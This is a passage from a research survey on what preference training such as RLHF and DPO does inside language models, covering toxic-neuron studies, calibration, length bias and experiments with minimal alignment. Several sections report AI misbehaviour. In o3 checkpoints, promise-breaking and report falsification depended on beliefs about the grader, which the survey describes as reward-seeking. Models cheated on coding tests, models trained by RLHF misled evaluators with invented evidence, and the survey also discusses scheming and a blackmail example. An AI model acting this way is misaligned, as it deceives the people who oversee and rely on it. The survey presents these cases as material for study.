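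Lee and colleagues then applied DPO. The preferred answers were GPT-2's ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the rejected ones were continuations they had steered towards toxicity. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, by which point its toxicity score had fallen to 0.208.

The weights had barely changed. Every set of weights compared, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But the toxic neurons had lower activations on the same prompts because the residual stream that reached them had shifted.

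Suppose k · x is 3 for a toxic neuron before training. Its activation is then about 3, so it adds about three times its value vector v to the stream. If earlier layers shift the stream after training so that k · x becomes −0.5, the activation drops to about −0.15 and the neuron pushes very slightly against toxic words, even though k and v haven't changed. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset that bypasses the toxic regions.

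The offset comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, most of which moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the residual stream. This is because most neurons are inactive on any given input, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −d, its contribution to the stream changes by +0.1d. More than 70,000 neurons come before layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, so very small contributions can add up to a large shift.

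In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2's most probable word after "Holy" was a swear word before preference training. After training, "cow" ranked first and the swear word fourth. The swear word's probability had fallen, but not to zero, as expected from the mathematics of the objective.

### Toxic neurons explain only part of the drop

Yang and colleagues, including Lee, later found that this account is incomplete. In each pretrained model, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO, leaving all other weights and neurons alone. If DPO mainly reduces the activations of toxic neurons, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of the improvement.

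| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons | Toxicity after changing four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 0.278 |

Even in GPT-2, the most toxic neurons account for only a quarter of the drop in toxicity after DPO. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons push the residual stream less towards the toxic direction than they did before DPO, and the others push it more. The toxicity score falls because the reductions slightly outweigh the increases.

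Yang and colleagues divide the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. The neurons that point towards toxicity become less active, and those that point away from it become more active. Changing all four groups at once reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. This is weaker confirmation than it may appear, because the researchers had selected these neurons for moving in the helpful direction under DPO and left out all those that moved the other way.

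Still, the training weakens toxic signals and also strengthens signals that oppose them. Both kinds of signal existed before training, so this is compatible with the view that preference training reweights what a model already has.

### The wrapper result

An earlier paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), suggested that fine-tuning leaves a model's abilities intact and covers them with a thin wrapper. It studied ordinary fine-tuning, without human preferences, on tasks so simple that the researchers knew exactly which abilities a model had.

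In one set-up, the researchers used Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into the weights of a small network. The network might start with a program that counts how often the letter "a" appears in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count the letter "b", using strings in which b's always outnumbered a's by the same amount. If that amount is three, the network can get every training answer right by counting a's as before and adding three. The paper calls this added step a wrapper. The underlying ability is unchanged, so the network fails on strings without the fixed difference.

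Networks that start from a program might behave oddly, so the researchers also tested a model that learned its abilities through training. They trained a small language model on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting a symbol or finding the symbol at a given position, and then fine-tuned it to count one symbol only. They also checked their conclusions on models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

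Fine-tuning rarely altered the original abilities in these experiments. The wrappers were often confined to a few weights or neurons, and a linear probe could still read the pretrained model's answer from the internal states of a model that no longer gave it. When Jain and colleagues trained such a model further on a task that called for the old ability, the ability returned after only a few parameter updates, so under the unlocking test it had never been lost. Suppressed abilities can therefore return after further training, even when that training has an unrelated purpose.

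The version of the counting task with a fixed difference makes a wrapper the easiest solution, so it doesn't show how often fine-tuning on ordinary text produces one. The wrappers also differ from the change Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, which was spread over all layers. They suggest that the KL penalty may explain this contrast, since ordinary fine-tuning has none. But the penalty applies to changes in the answers' probabilities, not to changes in the weights, so a small learning rate or a short training run could also be responsible.

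### How preference training organises its changes

Two papers from 2026 study larger models and several kinds of preference. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyse the difference between a model's weights before and after training. The change to any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, which can be ranked by size. They call the largest patterns the head of the update and the rest the tail. They trained Qwen and Llama models in 12 settings, with DPO and with reinforcement learning, and found a small head and a visible tail each time.

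To find out what the head and tail each do, the researchers trained two copies of one model with DPO, one on data that emphasised short, direct solutions and the other on data that emphasised working through several steps. They then added only the head or only the tail of each update to the original model. The head alone produced most of the visible change, while the tail alone left the model behaving almost as it had before training. When they combined the head of one update with the tail of the other, the model behaved like the copy that had supplied the head.

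The tail apparently matters for learning, though it does little alone. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues restricted training to the head, the model learned something but fell short of the result from unrestricted training, especially on problems unlike the training data. Preference training may therefore be more than a small correction. A head of a few patterns is consistent with the finding that DPO changes many neurons slightly, because a single pattern can alter every weight in a matrix.

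These experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, so the updates could contain only a limited number of patterns from the start. The tests that separated head from tail measured problem-solving, so it is an assumption that the suppression of harmful behaviour divides in the same way.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, studied models' internal states during answer generation by switching off one component at a time, such as an attention head, and measuring whether the preferred answer became more or less likely. In one task, a document contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, and the preferred answer followed the document. The other tasks concerned the sentiment of film reviews and the quality of summaries. In models from GPT-2-large to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B, they found components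 that supported the preferred answer and components that worked against it, sometimes on the same input. In some cases, intervening on one component reversed the outcome.

DPO substantially changed how the model's components affected its choice of answer. It could weaken the components that worked against the preferred answer, but some could still work against it. On this evidence, a trained model may give the preferred answer because the components supporting it now outweigh those opposing it, even though the tendency towards the other answer is still active.

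The researchers also built small controllers that adjust the model's internal states at a few points without changing its weights. With between 256 and 16,384 trainable parameters, the controllers performed comparably to DPO in all three kinds of task. This again suggests that the models could already do most of what the preference data favoured. The comparison is loose because the DPO models were existing releases, trained on different data and with different amounts of compute.

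### Does "still present" mean "only suppressed"?

The evidence that abilities survive is fairly consistent, but it comes from small models. GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, the counting networks are smaller still, and the largest model in these papers has 14 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues' DPO run also ended after about 6,000 pairs. Such a short run would probably change most of the weights very little, and commercial assistants get far more post-training.

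Toxicity is also unusually convenient to study because in GPT-2 it is largely a matter of word choice, so researchers can look for vectors that promote particular words. Blackmail has no distinctive vocabulary, and it relies on general abilities. An agent that blackmails an engineer has to read emails, work out what the engineer fears and write a persuasive message. A useful assistant needs these abilities for harmless work, so training that removed them would ruin it. For behaviour of this kind, the only sensible goal is to make the model less likely to do it, and finding that the abilities remain does not show that the training failed.

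Even with toxicity, a good assistant should keep part of the ability. A model that moderates comments has to recognise abuse, and the probe in Lee and colleagues' experiment detects that kind of recognition. InstructGPT also kept the ability to write toxic text on request.

Small changes in the weights are also poor evidence that the model's computation stayed the same, though they do show that training did not rebuild the network. In GPT-2, training cut the toxicity score by more than half, even though every similarity score between the weights before and after training stayed at 0.99 or higher.

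*Teaching Claude Why* contains evidence both that training replaces an unwanted tendency and that the old tendency continues underneath. Training on transcripts that only demonstrated good behaviour did little, but transcripts that explained the reasons for it nearly eliminated the bad behaviour, as did conversations in which the assistant only gave advice. This is easier to explain if the training strengthened a general way of handling ethical problems than if it blocked particular actions. Yet Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a research-sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that part of the safety training was tied to the Claude character, and that outside it the model returned to the expectations it had formed in pretraining.

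Other research tries to remove the ability itself. Unlearning methods aim to delete knowledge from a finished model, and Lee and colleagues suggest that future alignment methods might eliminate the regions that produce toxic text instead of bypassing them. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes confining dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and dangerous applications) to separate modules that developers can switch off. This approach is much better suited to a body of facts, such as the details of a dangerous technology, than to deception or blackmail. It also starts in pretraining, before any preference training.

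### Better behaviour or better motives?

A model may misbehave less because it now does what its developers intend, or because it has learned what earns a good score. The two explanations predict the same behaviour whenever the behaviour developers want also scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call the second pattern reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its actions depend on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a program that checks answers or a monitor that watches a deployed system.

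Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because models can recognise the question as a test. In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by several of the same researchers, describes an earlier attempt to train models not to scheme, or pursue goals covertly. The method teaches a model to reason from written rules, so it is not pure preference training. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

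Their new method changes the model's beliefs before the test instead:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the company's leadership wants the opposite.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies then do the same task, and the researchers measure how far their behaviour differs.

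The documents state only what each party wants and never how an AI responds, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The documents also include the leadership's view, because without it a model might assume that everyone shared the grader's preference and follow that preference to please its developers.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but the coding task then turns out to be impossible without that tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and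 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, produced the same pattern.

The late checkpoint's honesty depended on a belief about the grader, and that dependence had grown during training. Anyone who saw only the 9% figure would miss this and conclude that the checkpoint was fairly honest.

The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model became more likely to follow the grader against users or leadership between the early and late checkpoints, while its behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and uncertain in the other two.

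Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in settings where they learned to cheat on coding tests. The original version of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something broader than a particular way of cheating.

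The paper doesn't establish that preference training produces reward-seeking, because the o3 run rewarded task performance. It was also a single run of one model family, and the checkpoints don't include the released o3. Most of the tests were short programming exercises. Training on millions of words of invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. The researchers had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked, so a finding of no reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret.

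But the results do weaken the inference from better behaviour to better motives, because the measurements at the start of this section count only what a model did. Preference training also rewards a model for satisfying a judge, so it could also encourage reward-seeking. Running the same measurement before and after preference training would show whether it does. The o3 experiments can't provide that comparison, because none of the checkpoints had gone through safety training.

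## Does preference training improve knowledge and reasoning?

The best-known evidence that preference training adds no knowledge comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a range of school and professional exams. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

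This comparison covers only multiple-choice questions. OpenAI excluded written answers because a model that follows instructions better has an advantage in writing them. Equal averages can also hide gains on some exams and losses on others.

RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, where the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and a wrong option repeats the proverb that you can't. A pretrained model is likely to continue with the proverb because it is common in text, so RLHF may have changed which answer the model gives without changing its knowledge. OpenAI also did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

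### Calibration gets worse

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the probability that the model assigned to each option. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

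The solution to the RLHF objective shows how this can happen while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a pretrained model gives two options probabilities of 70% and 30%, and in such cases the more likely option is right 70% of the time. If a reward model with similar knowledge scores that option one point higher, RLHF with β = 0.5 changes the probabilities to 94.5% and 5.5%. The model still picks the same option, which is still right only 70% of the time.

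In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the pretrained and post-trained versions of each model 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The pretrained versions made between 38 and 104 of these confident errors, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.8 to 26.2 percentage points after post-training.

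Part of the increase came from the chat format, but three of the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their pretrained versions when given plain text prompts. The exact ratios are unreliable, since Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison and 924 in the test of chat formats. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair. This does not prove that the models lost knowledge, because a model's score also depends on how well the prompt suits it.

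These figures are for post-training as a whole. More direct evidence about preference training comes from a modified form of DPO that limits how far the model can favour one answer over another. It reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO. Calibration can also vary with the wording of a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the pretrained version.

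### Small models lose and large ones gain

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared models of several sizes before and after RLHF. Between pretraining and RLHF, they only trained the models to behave as if a fixed prompt were always present. Their study therefore isolates the effect of RLHF better than the InstructGPT results do, since InstructGPT was first fine-tuned on answers written by people.

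The researchers averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including science questions, general knowledge and predicting how a passage continues. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of small models, sometimes severely, and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With examples in the prompt, the large models scored about the same before and after RLHF.

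This suggests that RLHF and worked examples helped the large models in much the same way, as we would expect from elicitation. The large RLHF models beat the pretrained ones on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with no answer options. TriviaQA is the benchmark that depends most directly on recalling facts.

Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models already trained on code. The preference comparisons covered ordinary conversation, but the models also became better at writing Python, presumably because they followed instructions better in general.

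They warn that experiments on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about how much alignment reduces performance. Model size can't fully explain the reduction, though, because InstructGPT's scores fell on some benchmarks even at 175 billion parameters.

### Scores after each stage in open models

Most developers publish scores only for finished models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives scores after each stage of post-training for two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, developed mainly at ETH Zurich and EPFL. Both models went through SFT and RLVR before DPO, so the table shows how their scores changed during preference training. All scores are percentages, measured with the models' optional reasoning mode switched off.

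| Benchmark | 8B before DPO | 8B after | 70B before DPO | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 43.0 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.5 | 80.7 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 39.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 86.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
| AlpacaEval (approval by a judge model) | 20.6 | 32.7 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
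| Average of 37 development benchmarks | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of 6 held-out benchmarks | 50.2 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

DPO did more here than RLHF did for GPT-4's exam average. The larger model gained 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro, though it lost 8.5 on BBH. Because preference labels carry so little information, the model probably already had much of the knowledge behind the MMLU-Pro gain. Scores for the pretrained model would help to test this, but the stage-by-stage results do not include them. Some of the gain may also come from imitation, because the 70B model's training included pairs from a pool of answers collected in advance.

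The average gain was much smaller on the six benchmarks that the developers had held out of development, at 2.4 points for the small model and 0.7 for the large one. With the reasoning mode on, the held-out gains were 1.6 and 2.9 points. Developers keep the choices that do well on the tests they watch, which may explain part of this difference, but the held-out tests may also be harder to improve on. One of them, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing earns 25%. The Apertus models scored about 30% before and after DPO, which is too close to guessing to reveal much about their knowledge.

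*Stick to What You Know* (2026) examines factual claims in the answers of another open model, OLMo 3 7B. After DPO, the model made more claims supported by the evidence than it did after SFT, and it refused more often. The increase in refusals does not explain the increase in supported claims, though refusals can make a model more reliable without adding to its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning alone did at least as well when its example answers matched what the model had already learned in pretraining. On one of the tests, a model trained this way had a higher share of supported claims than any of the OLMo versions, so the improvement did not require preference training.

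The smaller Apertus model had one more stage of training to make it follow a charter of principles published by its developers. Its AlpacaEval score, which is based on a judge's preferences between answers, rose by another 10 points. Its average on the development benchmarks rose by only 0.2 and its held-out average fell by 0.9, so these tests gave no clear evidence that it had gained knowledge.

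### When judges approve more wrong answers

People can also prefer answers that are no more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests (34 on average) for the problem.

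The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on example answers and then trained them with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers.

The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests of its problem. This reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Still, the experiment only imitates RLHF, and a program could obviously earn the reward by passing those two tests without solving the problem.

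Evaluators then judged the models' pre- and post-PPO answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each answer. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
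| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance. The trained models cited more convincing invented evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program, but only the earlier program failed an evaluator's first test.

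In a separate run, the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers. The models then improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often. PPO could therefore teach these models to do the tasks better, and the misleading answers came from rewarding the judges' approval rather than correctness.

That gap was unusually wide in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about fifteen minutes to read, but evaluators had only three. The models are also small and old. The results apply best to work that judges can't check properly, which may become more common as people give AI systems harder tasks.

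### How much of the improvement is length

Longer answers are a simpler way to win approval. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD has dialogues labeled according to the prompts given to a language model. On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens.

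To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. Improvements other than length would raise rewards within the bands. These within-band gains made up only 2% of the total reward gain in WebGPT, 27% in RLCD and 53% in Stack. The Stack figure was higher partly because its answers had little room to get longer.

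They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length:

| Data | Wins against SFT model after ordinary PPO | Wins after PPO for length alone |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The judges in this comparison were language models simulating human preferences, and they may themselves have favoured long answers. But training had changed more than length. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT SFT model, those answers won only 48% of comparisons, although they were longer than the answers of the model trained for length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

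The problem came mainly from the reward model. After the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It had apparently learned little about those answers besides their length. Repeating preference training can make this worse. *AIPO* (2024) found that several rounds on synthetic comparisons improved performance but also increased the tendency to exploit length.

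A longer answer may be more useful, and for a difficult problem it may contain the steps that lead to a correct result. Preference training can reward those steps if the comparisons favour correct answers.

### Comparisons labelled by the correct answer

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built comparisons this way in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started with Llama-2-70B-chat, which had already received ordinary assistant training, and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. A program compared each final answer with the known one, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. They trained the model on these pairs, had the new model write new solutions, and repeated the process.

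Accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. The same approach raised scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 77.8% to 86.7%, and on MATH from 12.5% to 20.8%. The preferred solutions for GSM8K included some written by people, so imitating them may have contributed to the gain. ARC has no such solutions, so the model improved there by learning only from its own reasoning, even though wrong reasoning can reach the right option by luck.

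The training method also mattered. Standard DPO on the first round's pairs reached 61.8% on GSM8K, below the 63.5% from supervised fine-tuning on the human solutions, and it did not help on MATH. DPO trains the model to make the preferred solution more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even as both become less likely. For example, if a correct solution becomes a third as likely and a wrong one a tenth as likely, the correct one has gained relative to the wrong one, but the model writes it less often. Pang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards a higher probability for the preferred solution, which raised GSM8K accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1%.

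Wen and colleagues got very different results from the same algorithm by changing the reward, and Pang and colleagues did so from the same comparisons by changing the algorithm. So a finding that "RLHF does not improve reasoning" may hold for one set of preferences and one training objective but not for preference training in general. Training with a general reward model may even make reasoning worse. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) lists a GSM8K accuracy of 53.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 46.8% after PPO with such a reward model.

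*LegalDrill* (2026) cites several later papers that also suggest repeated rounds of DPO can improve reasoning. However, some developers now train reasoning in other stages. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning and coding, then adds RLHF at the end to improve open-ended answers that no program can reliably check.

### What benchmark scores can miss

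Higher scores like those of Pang and colleagues may still come from elicitation. Choosing the most common of 32 answers from the original model for each GSM8K problem gave 70.7% accuracy. Voting alone raised accuracy by 15 points, compared with 26 points from four rounds of training. The original model would have scored at least as well on the sampling test as it did with voting, and perhaps much better. The trained model, giving one answer per problem, did better than the vote, but that comparison does not show whether it could solve problems that the original model never solved.

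Allowing more attempts per problem can reverse a result. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a model that did better on competition maths after RLVR than its DPO predecessor when both had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when both had 256. Comparing one attempt per problem before and after training can't detect this. Pang and colleagues also tested each model on the kind of problem it had trained on, so their gains aren't evidence of a general improvement in reasoning.

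An unchanged score is also weak evidence that nothing improved. Suppose a report takes 20 steps and a model has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. It completes the report correctly 36% of the time. If preference training teaches it to reread its work and correct half its mistakes, the success rate rises to 60%. A multiple-choice exam that asks only for a letter doesn't let the model reread its work, so its score could stay the same.

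Approval ratings are a poor way to look for such gains, because judges may be responding to length or to a persuasive mistake. Open-ended tasks with hidden checks are better, such as the Python problems Bai and colleagues used, where programs had to pass tests. The Apertus results are less encouraging than theirs. DPO lowered both models' scores on HumanEval. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the larger model's score rose from 56.4% to 62.2% and the smaller one's stayed at about 51%. These tests involve short programs, so they are weak evidence about work that takes a person hours or days.

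## How little has to be added to turn a pretrained model into an assistant?

If a pretrained model already has most of an assistant's abilities, a very small addition should be enough to make it an assistant. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by adding a thousand example answers, a prompt, or three hand-written rules, and each produced a recognisable assistant. But maths scores keep rising with much more training than that, and almost none of these experiments isolate the effect of preference training.

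### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" for its proposal that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, without any preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform, helpful tone.

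Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. DaVinci003 started from a different base model, so comparing it with LIMA doesn't isolate what RLHF contributed.

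LIMA's original training examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange. In ten live conversations, 45.2% of its replies were excellent and 15 of 42 failed to do what the user asked. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues to the training set, 76.1% were excellent and only 1 of 46 failed. By the unlocking test, the model probably already had the ability to hold longer conversations, since 30 examples were enough to bring it out.

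In a smaller model, helpfulness ratings stayed flat as the number of Stack Exchange examples increased up to 16-fold, but more varied prompts and better answers raised them.

### A prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, wrote a prompt called URIAL and left the model's weights unchanged. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample exchanges. It is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request. OpenAI models scored the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table shows the average scores.

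| Base model | With a plain template | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

With this prompt, two of the three base models beat the versions their developers had tuned. Mistral's tuned model had apparently lost some knowledge. It answered that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the prompted base model gave the new name.

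Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL with more base models on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations. Only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both from the original study, matched their official tuned versions. Scores were much worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. Lin and colleagues themselves expected that coding and maths might still require training.

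They also examined what tuning had changed by having the tuned version of Llama-2-7B write answers and checking how the base model ranked each token given the same text so far. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "However" and "sorry".

The base model's agreement with the tuned model at most positions may understate how much tuning changes, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. Even then, its first choice would differ about 45 times in a 200-token answer, and a single early "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet knowing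 which of its other moves to change could be very complicated.

### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues therefore tested how simple the change could be. They adapted Llama-2-7B in several incomplete ways and had a judge model compare each version with one fine-tuned normally on LIMA's data. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Addition to the base model | Win rate |
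|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| LIMA's answers without the instructions | 43.3% |
| School maths problems with solutions | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |

Training on answers alone gives a model no information about which answer suits which request, but the base model already had that information. Given an instruction, it assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer from a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after normal fine-tuning. Even when the base model ranked the right answer higher, both answers may have been too improbable for it to write.

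The results from models trained on a single task are more surprising. The model trained on maths problems answered ordinary questions in ordinary prose, though it often ended with the marker that the maths data uses for a final answer. The exception was the model trained on chess, which replied to almost everything with a chess game.

The three rules directly adjust the probability of each next token, regardless of the user's request. They make stopping more likely as the answer gets longer, penalise tokens the model has already used, and change the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, including "I" and "should".

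A win rate of about 24% is still far from equality. Llama 2 may also have seen instruction examples during pretraining, which would make the results less remarkable. But the researchers obtained similar results with OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such examples. The researchers also note that including them is becoming common, so a newer "base" model may have had some assistant training before anyone fine-tunes it.

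### Where more examples keep helping

All these experiments mostly measured whether an answer looked like a good assistant's answer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured correctness instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or questions that require several steps. Scores rose roughly as a power law:

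score ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The law must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it describes steady improvement over the range tested.

GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B, one on LIMA's data and one on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. Win rates like those reported for LIMA can therefore badly misrepresent a model's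 mathematical ability.

Another experiment tested whether training on reasoning helps a model use new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended and wrote questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the artist who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. With the event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of these questions. A copy trained on older multi-step questions answered 71%, and a copy trained on LIMA's data answered 48%. Learning to answer questions at all seems to explain only part of the gain.

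These results contradict the idea that a small number of examples is enough for every task. They don't show that fine-tuning created the reasoning ability, because the researchers did not test how many of the problems the base model could solve when given many attempts.

### Measuring the addition in bits

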